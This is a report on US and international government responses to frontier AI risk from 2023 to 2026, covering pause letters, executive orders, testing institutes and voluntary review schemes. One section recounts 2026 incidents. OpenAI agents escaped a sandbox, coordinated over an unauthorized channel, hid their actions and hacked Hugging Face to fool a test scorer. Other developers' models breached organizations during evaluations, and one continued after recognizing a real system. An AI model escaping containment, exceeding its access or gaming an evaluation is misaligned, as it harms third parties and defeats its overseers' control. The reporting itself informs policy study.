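# Government committees and international talks on the risks of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

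## What alarmed governments and what kinds of bodies they set up

Since 2023, governments have treated frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a possible danger to the public in their own right. These models can write, program and, increasingly, act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of them. Governments have responded with task forces, legislative inquiries, testing institutes, scientific panels and talks with one another. Most of these bodies can study, test or advise, but few can order a company to stop.

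Governments' concern about advanced AI rose sharply twice. In 2023 it rested largely on forecasts by researchers and executives about systems that did not yet exist. By the summer of 2026, companies were reporting that their own models had broken into other organizations' computers.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also signed. According to the institute's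 *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have applied to AI research in general or to systems already on the market.

No leading laboratory announced such a pause. The letter's signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These proposals bear more directly than the pause on what governments did next.

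In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He then headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement published on May 30 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but none from Meta did, according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

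The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took the gravest risks seriously. Its single sentence proposed no measures, so people who would have disagreed about a moratorium could easily sign it, but it left governments with a priority and no program. It also attracted suspicion because some of the signatories were selling the technology they warned about. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in its headline.

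### The incidents of 2026

By the spring of 2026, much of the concern was about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, which officials could test. That spring the British government's testing institute examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a prominent example of how far such abilities had come, and a real attack followed in July.

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The agents (models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps) had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was behind it.

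On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

The scale of the attack on Hugging Face became clear on August 26, when OpenAI published a technical report and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages through an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not notice for a week. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether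 the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, and it found its own connection to the attack only on July 20.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but that the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 had not learned how significant this was.

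OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August account is similar, and adds that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message channel came from 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. No human had directed the attack, and it did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It quarantined the internal model, delayed training runs and tightened its monitoring.

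In response to the news, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 past test runs. On July 30 it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. In September the company reported a fourth incident.

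Meta's case became public on August 5. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that the company's Muse Spark model had entered the systems of one unnamed firm and, according to the news site The Information, altered them. Google waited the longest to disclose its case. Its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and Google had known since late July. It confirmed the breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and that a public announcement was unnecessary because the model had done no damage.

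The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents happened during evaluations run by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for the large developers. A configuration error had left internet access open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier themselves. Anthropic therefore regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. That is a fair account of how they began, although the company has an interest in presenting them this way. It explains less well why Claude Opus 4.7, in all four of the runs that reached one company, recognized that the system was real and continued. A newer internal model stopped once it had evidence that the system was real. Google says that Gemini also stopped in each case, but so far only Google's own statement supports this.

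Hugging Face, the developers and the press brought these incidents to light. No government inspector did.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal that carried 1,171 signatures in one early version and later passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They worried that if AI systems come to do most of the work of building better AI systems, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

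Whereas the letter of March 2023 asked for a pause, this one asked for the tools that would make a pause possible. Those tools do not exist yet, and even the signatories disagree about them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them left beside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

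Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the general idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that society might need time to harden itself against the new capabilities. In September, President Trump rejected limits on development, saying that he worried more about losing the American lead over China. Later that month, he and the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. In a September poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64 percent of Americans thought that AI had developed too fast.

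### The risks that governments name

Official documents usually sort the dangers into three classes, though the names vary. Misuse means using a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a weapon. Accidents and loss of control cover harm that no user intended, from a faulty answer in a hospital to a system that its operators can no longer correct or shut down. Harm to society means damage that builds up through ordinary use, such as lost jobs, mass propaganda or the concentration of power in a few firms.

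The July breach counts as an accident or loss of control, because no person intended it. But the same skill would make a model useful to a criminal, so a body with a mandate for only accidents or only misuse could overlook half of the problem. Different experts study harm to society, and they use a different kind of evidence. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that more than 200 economists and AI figures were urging action on economic disruption. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will bring large productivity gains, told him that 10 percent of jobs were likely to be displaced within a decade.

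Experts disagree most about extreme loss-of-control outcomes, including human extinction. There are no past cases to calculate a frequency from, so every probability is a personal judgment. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

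Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If automated research suddenly accelerates progress, developers may get only one chance to make a powerful system safe. If progress stays gradual, they can find and fix each generation's faults before the next. Experts also disagree about how far to generalize from today's models. OpenAI's agents hid their actions and worked around technical controls, as pessimists had predicted, but they were pursuing a test score under reduced safeguards and often got in one another's way. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the runs it described, and warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

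Some people still suspect that warnings about advanced AI are marketing. This is somewhat plausible when the warnings come from executives with products to sell, and much less so when they come from academics such as Bengio.

### Six kinds of body

A legislative committee consists of elected members who examine a subject on behalf of their chamber. It can hold hearings, call witnesses and draft bills, and many committees can compel testimony or documents. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions after the Hugging Face breach, as his subcommittee prepared an investigation. A committee cannot make law alone. It needs the votes of the full chamber and usually agreement from outside the chamber, and its priorities can change with the next election.

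An executive task force brings together officials from several departments under a president, prime minister or minister. It can start work within weeks and coordinate how the departments use their existing powers. It cannot give itself new powers over companies, and a new government can dissolve it quickly.

Advisory boards draw on people outside government, typically company executives, academics and campaigners, who offer knowledge that officials lack. Ministers can ignore their advice, and board members who work for AI developers have a conflict of interest.

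Testing institutes, often called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes, employ technical staff who examine models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. They are the kind of body most likely to discover something a developer missed or kept quiet. But in most countries they rely on developers to share models voluntarily, and they cannot block a release. The events of 2026 also showed that a test of hacking ability can itself cause a breach if the test environment is not properly sealed.

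A scientific panel reviews the available research and reports where experts agree and where they do not, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Its reports give governments with few specialists of their own a common starting point. The panel normally runs no tests and has no right to a company's unpublished data. Its findings can become outdated within months.

Diplomatic dialogues range from summits of many states to a channel between two. They can produce joint declarations, contacts between technical staff and an agreed way to warn the other side of a serious incident. They create no legal duty without a treaty, and even a treaty needs national laws before it applies to most companies. Still, *Pacing the Frontier* describes a problem between countries, which no national body can solve alone.

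None of these six bodies is the kind of regulator the March 2023 letter called for, with the power to license, fine or forbid. The European Union came closest to creating one.

### Five questions of scope

A body's name is a poor guide to what it can achieve, since one government's task force may have more authority than another's institute. The answers to five questions are a better guide.

1. Which systems and risks does it cover? Rules may draw the line by computing power, cost, revenue or tested ability. They may also exempt whole categories: Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that the Trump administration planned to leave open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of its voluntary testing. A body that examined only commercial products would have missed the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach.

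2. Who sits on it? Elected members bring authority, technical staff can check a company's claims, and executives know what happens inside the laboratories. Each group also has its own interests and blind spots.

3. What information can it get? METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI limited their review to July 7–13, although the first warning signs dated from May. As Forlini noted, OpenAI's own report left out the prompt it had given the agents.

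4. What powers does it have? Some bodies can only request cooperation, while others can demand documents, require reports or impose penalties. Google decided for itself that three breaches needed no public announcement. A duty to report would have taken that decision out of its hands.

5. What must it deliver, and when? Five weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and its full report, and in that time both Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. A body that reports once a year will often be describing models that their developers have already replaced.

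## The US executive branch from 2023 to 2025

The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI developers, and on July 21, 2023, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies promised significant new security testing and agreed to treat model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, as core intellectual property. They also promised to work on watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on each system's capabilities and limits. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, adds that the testing would come before deployment and that the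 companies would share information about managing risks.

Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming. Until then, no regulator could enforce the promises, and keeping them was largely up to each company.

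### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers far more than frontier models. Its eight guiding principles include support for workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The reporting duty in section 4.2 mattered most to the leading developers.

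Congress had passed no law that specifically allowed the president to demand information from AI developers, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order cited the need to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defense and critical infrastructure. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports.

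The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
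- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

A developer cannot be sure that a model has these abilities before training and testing it, so the order also set a provisional threshold that a company could calculate in advance. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could replace both figures with other technical conditions after consulting the defense, energy, intelligence and foreign policy agencies.

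Developers had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, along with the measures taken in response.

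The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events and a model's ability to copy itself.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. At that speed a cluster would need a little under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, although real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Biden also used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign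 customer who rented their machines to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

If a company's tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon, Section 4.2 required the company to report the result and describe its countermeasures, but did not forbid it to release the model. The section did not require models to be licensed or to meet a safety standard.

### The institute and its tests

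The Commerce Department placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. On July 26, 2024, NIST released a first public draft of guidance on managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models. That day was the deadline for NIST's guidelines, 270 days after Biden signed the order.

The institute also needed models to test. On August 29, 2024, the government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute early access to major new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Both companies signed the memoranda voluntarily, so the institute's access did not depend on the reporting duty in Biden's order. This later helped the testing outlast the order.

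The best-known product of this arrangement is the American and British institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes it, and the institutes' technical report covers their methods and the limits of their results. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024.

In October and November 2024 the institute also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with its British and Singaporean counterparts. They used three existing benchmarks, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. NIST acknowledged that models had probably already come close to the maximum score on the first two. The exercise could therefore show little about the dangers of Llama, but its purpose was for the three institutes to learn how to run a test together. Their technical staff met every week to compare methods and results.

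### TRAINS

Some of the most important tests, such as checking whether a model's advice on nuclear material is accurate, require secret information that a standards agency does not hold. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health.

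The TRAINS agencies' remit covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They were to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks jointly and run red-team exercises. Unlike the two advisory bodies of the period, TRAINS had no seats for companies.

### The Homeland Security board

Biden's order also required the secretary of homeland security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The board covered the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and transport, a narrower subject than its name suggests. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory". The secretary could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms and remove them at will, and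 chaired the board without a vote.

The 22 founding members included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board Tags Public, Private Sectors* reports that public officials, academics and civil rights advocates were also members. Critics objected that nobody represented open-source developers, according to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*. Because the subject was sensitive, the secretary had exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to meet in public. This made it harder for outsiders to see how much the AI executives influenced the board's advice.

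The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published on November 14, 2024, less than ten weeks before the change of president. It sorts the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. It has separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The board wanted developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. In its announcement, reposted in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, the department conceded that no comprehensive regulation existed.

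### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) predates the order and was established under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Its members come from universities, non-profits, civil society and companies. They advise the president on many subjects, including competitiveness, research, the workforce and legal accountability, so frontier risk is only a small part of their work.

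In November 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) proposed monitoring emerging risks through adverse event reporting, the kind of system doctors and drug companies use to report side effects. The proposal appears in the list of recommendations in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*.

### Revocation and the argument over burden

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in a single line of a much longer order, section 2(ggg), according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. A second order that week required senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to draw up an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

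In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the new secretary of commerce, argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

This objection is weak when applied to the institute, whose guidelines and testing agreements were voluntary, but stronger when applied to the direction of Biden's policy. His order directed officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and his Commerce Department could have extended the reporting duty to smaller models without a vote in Congress. A developer in 2024 could reasonably have expected more rules.

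Supporters of the reporting requirement reply that it put little burden on developers and gave the government information it could not easily get elsewhere. The order's text supports the first claim fairly well. The requirement applied to companies that could afford enormous training runs, and a careful developer would produce much of the required material anyway, such as test results and security measures. The usefulness of the information is harder to judge because the reports went to officials and not to the public.

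The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of what the government lost with the reporting duty, which covered models in development as well as those on sale. If OpenAI's unreleased internal model exceeded the threshold, the company would have had to report the model's existence, its security arrangements and its results in tests of hacking ability. But section 4.2 did not specifically require companies to report incidents, so it might not have revealed the breach any sooner.

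### What happened to the bodies

The Homeland Security board was the first to be disbanded. A memo of January 20, 2025, which Reuters saw, dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees to end "the misuse of resources". A letter of January 29 on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because no qualified replacements were ready. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other advisory bodies and programs, effective March 7.

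On January 28, NAIAC approved a draft report with ten priorities for the new president, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. NAIAC (2025) repeatedly cited orders from Trump's first term and argued that American leadership in AI innovation depended on progress in the science of safety. It asked the administration to authorize the AI Safety Institute and increase its funding. It also suggested that the administration use the Paris summit in February to announce AI priorities that would benefit all Americans. The United States refused to sign the joint declaration at that summit.

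In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* still invited nominations for members but listed no upcoming meetings. The committee exists by statute, so a president cannot abolish it by order, but an administration can leave it idle.

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would stay within NIST but be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems for back doors and other malicious behavior, and defend American companies against what the US Department of Commerce called burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments.

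Opinions differed on how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name and attributed this continuity to support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

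MacKenzie's account is more accurate on the daily work of testing, which continued with the same kind of voluntary access, but Carvao's is more accurate on CAISI's mandate. Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a danger in its own right, and Lutnick's statement does not mention it as a risk of American models. CAISI is still free to study it, because the statement introduces its examples of risks with "such as". However, an agency that concentrates on demonstrable risks will tend to put off those for which the evidence is disputed, as it was for loss of control in mid-2025.

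TRAINS survived and grew. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. It dealt with national security, which both administrations cared about, and it placed no demands on companies.

### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its three themes were innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan gave CAISI a role in working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, but it did not restore the reporting duty.

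In the plan, the White House chose the Chief AI Officer Council, which Biden's budget office had set up in 2024 under the revoked order, as the main place for agencies to coordinate their own adoption of AI. That July, MeriTalk could find no current information on the council's membership or functions. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the plan. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains that the hearing would help members prepare a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act, the legal basis for NAIAC.

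By then, states had begun to legislate. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It reintroduced at the state level, in a different form, a duty that Trump had removed at the federal level.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered obstacles to a single national policy. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws.

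The administration argued that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That is a real burden, especially for small firms, but the usual remedy is a federal standard, and there was none for frontier models at the end of 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump needed the courts or Congress to do it. The California law therefore remained in force, while the federal government relied on voluntary testing. In June 2026, Trump issued an order on the cyber capabilities of the most capable models.

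## The US executive branch in 2026

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration opposed new federal duties for AI developers and was preparing to challenge state laws in court. In March it asked Congress for a single national standard, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts. By December the administration had set up a classified test of hacking ability, signed an accord with six companies and created two task forces. None of these steps created a general power to regulate, as officials made clear.

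The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* traces the faster pace of the administration's work on AI security to April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defenses before the technology spread. Hacking was an easier subject for this White House than most AI risks because it falls under national security, tests can measure how well a model does it, and the government's own networks are among the likely targets.

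### The postponed signing

The White House planned to issue an executive order on May 21 and had invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing that day. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he objected to parts of the text, after a debate inside the administration about how to balance cybersecurity against support for American developers. He said he worried that the government would slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

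Politico published a leaked draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the text signed after the delay nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also requires the lead agencies to consult the secretary of commerce, whose department houses CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute.

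### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in private on June 2. The order deals mainly with defending computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian federal networks. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm any they found and help distribute fixes.

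Section 3, which concerns the developers, gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. These were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

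Unlike Biden's revoked order, Trump's contains no reporting duty or computing threshold. It covers only models that perform well enough on the classified cyber tests. The tests measure one danger more directly than a computing threshold does, but they leave out others. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not qualify on those grounds.

### One model's path through the review

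If a developer suspects that a model it is training is unusually good at breaking into computers, the developer can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not require developers to ask.

If it does, the agencies assess the model with the classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA then decides whether the result passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. The agencies may share their assessment with the developer.

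Once the NSA has designated the model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as the 30 days before public release, which comes later. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in important systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. During the government's access, the framework must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders.

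The developer then releases the model when it chooses. The order sets no minimum safety standard and gives no official a veto. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what agencies can claim under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

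Ropes & Gray's lawyers see several difficulties for companies. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they could on an ordinary federal rule. Foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Firms that receive early access as trusted partners could gain an advantage over competitors. The lawyers also think a voluntary scheme could become a requirement in practice if many companies take part, because staying out would attract suspicion.

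There is a good argument for choosing the NSA, which has more hacking expertise than a civilian standards body and knows more about which weaknesses foreign governments exploit. But the agency also uses software vulnerabilities to gather intelligence, so its interest in a powerful hacking model goes beyond public safety.

### The ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models

Within weeks of the signing, the government went beyond voluntary review when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals. Officials were concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and eventually made changes that addressed the administration's objections.

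The Straits Times did not report the legal authority for the ban. The June 2 order does not provide it, because the review it sets up is voluntary. Export control law is a plausible basis. The Commerce Department administers that law, and its rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when both parties are in the United States. That would explain why the department based the ban on nationality, which has little to do with whether a safeguard works. This is an inference from the form of the ban, and the department has not confirmed it.

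Under the ban, a company withdrew models because officials were not satisfied with their safeguards, an effect that Trump's order had disclaimed. Anthropic and OpenAI resented what they saw as inconsistent treatment under a program the administration had presented as voluntary. They hoped the August framework would make the reviews more predictable.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the complaints by proposing an independent regulatory agency that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Its model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar. Such an agency would be more independent of the White House than the existing reviews, but less independent of the industry. In early August it was unclear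 whether Bessent's plan was part of the June order or a separate effort.

### The secret framework

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites an early July Financial Times report that the administration was in talks with companies about standards for releasing advanced models. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had completed the framework by August 1, on schedule. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. This appears to conflict with the order, which told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers".

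Officials confirmed that the document existed but said little else. CBS News could not obtain details of its contents for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the test metrics or a starting date. The framework was still confidential on September 10. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place.

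OpenAI is the clearest example of a company taking part. Altman said in early September that it had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement shows that a review happened, but not what the agencies found, whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Attendance at the August briefing is weaker evidence that the other companies took part, because a developer could attend and then decline the terms.

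CAISI's part is also unclear. The order does not mention the center, and it mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as a body to consult. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the commerce secretary's role as assisting with the classified benchmarks. CAISI may do more in practice, since Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations of advanced models already under way, and Altman spoke of working closely with the American and British safety institutes. But the NSA makes the formal decision about a model, so the civilian center with the longest experience of testing frontier models has no guaranteed part in that decision.

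The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for publication. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some may reveal weaknesses in government systems. Those reasons do not apply to the rules of participation, the length of a typical review or the number of models examined. Semafor also noted that secrecy creates a practical problem for smaller developers, which would have to decide whether to join the scheme without seeing its terms.

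### The accord with six companies

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ynet's Hebrew-language report *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* names the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX the White House counts among the six companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the first voluntary commitments in 2023, are not on the list.

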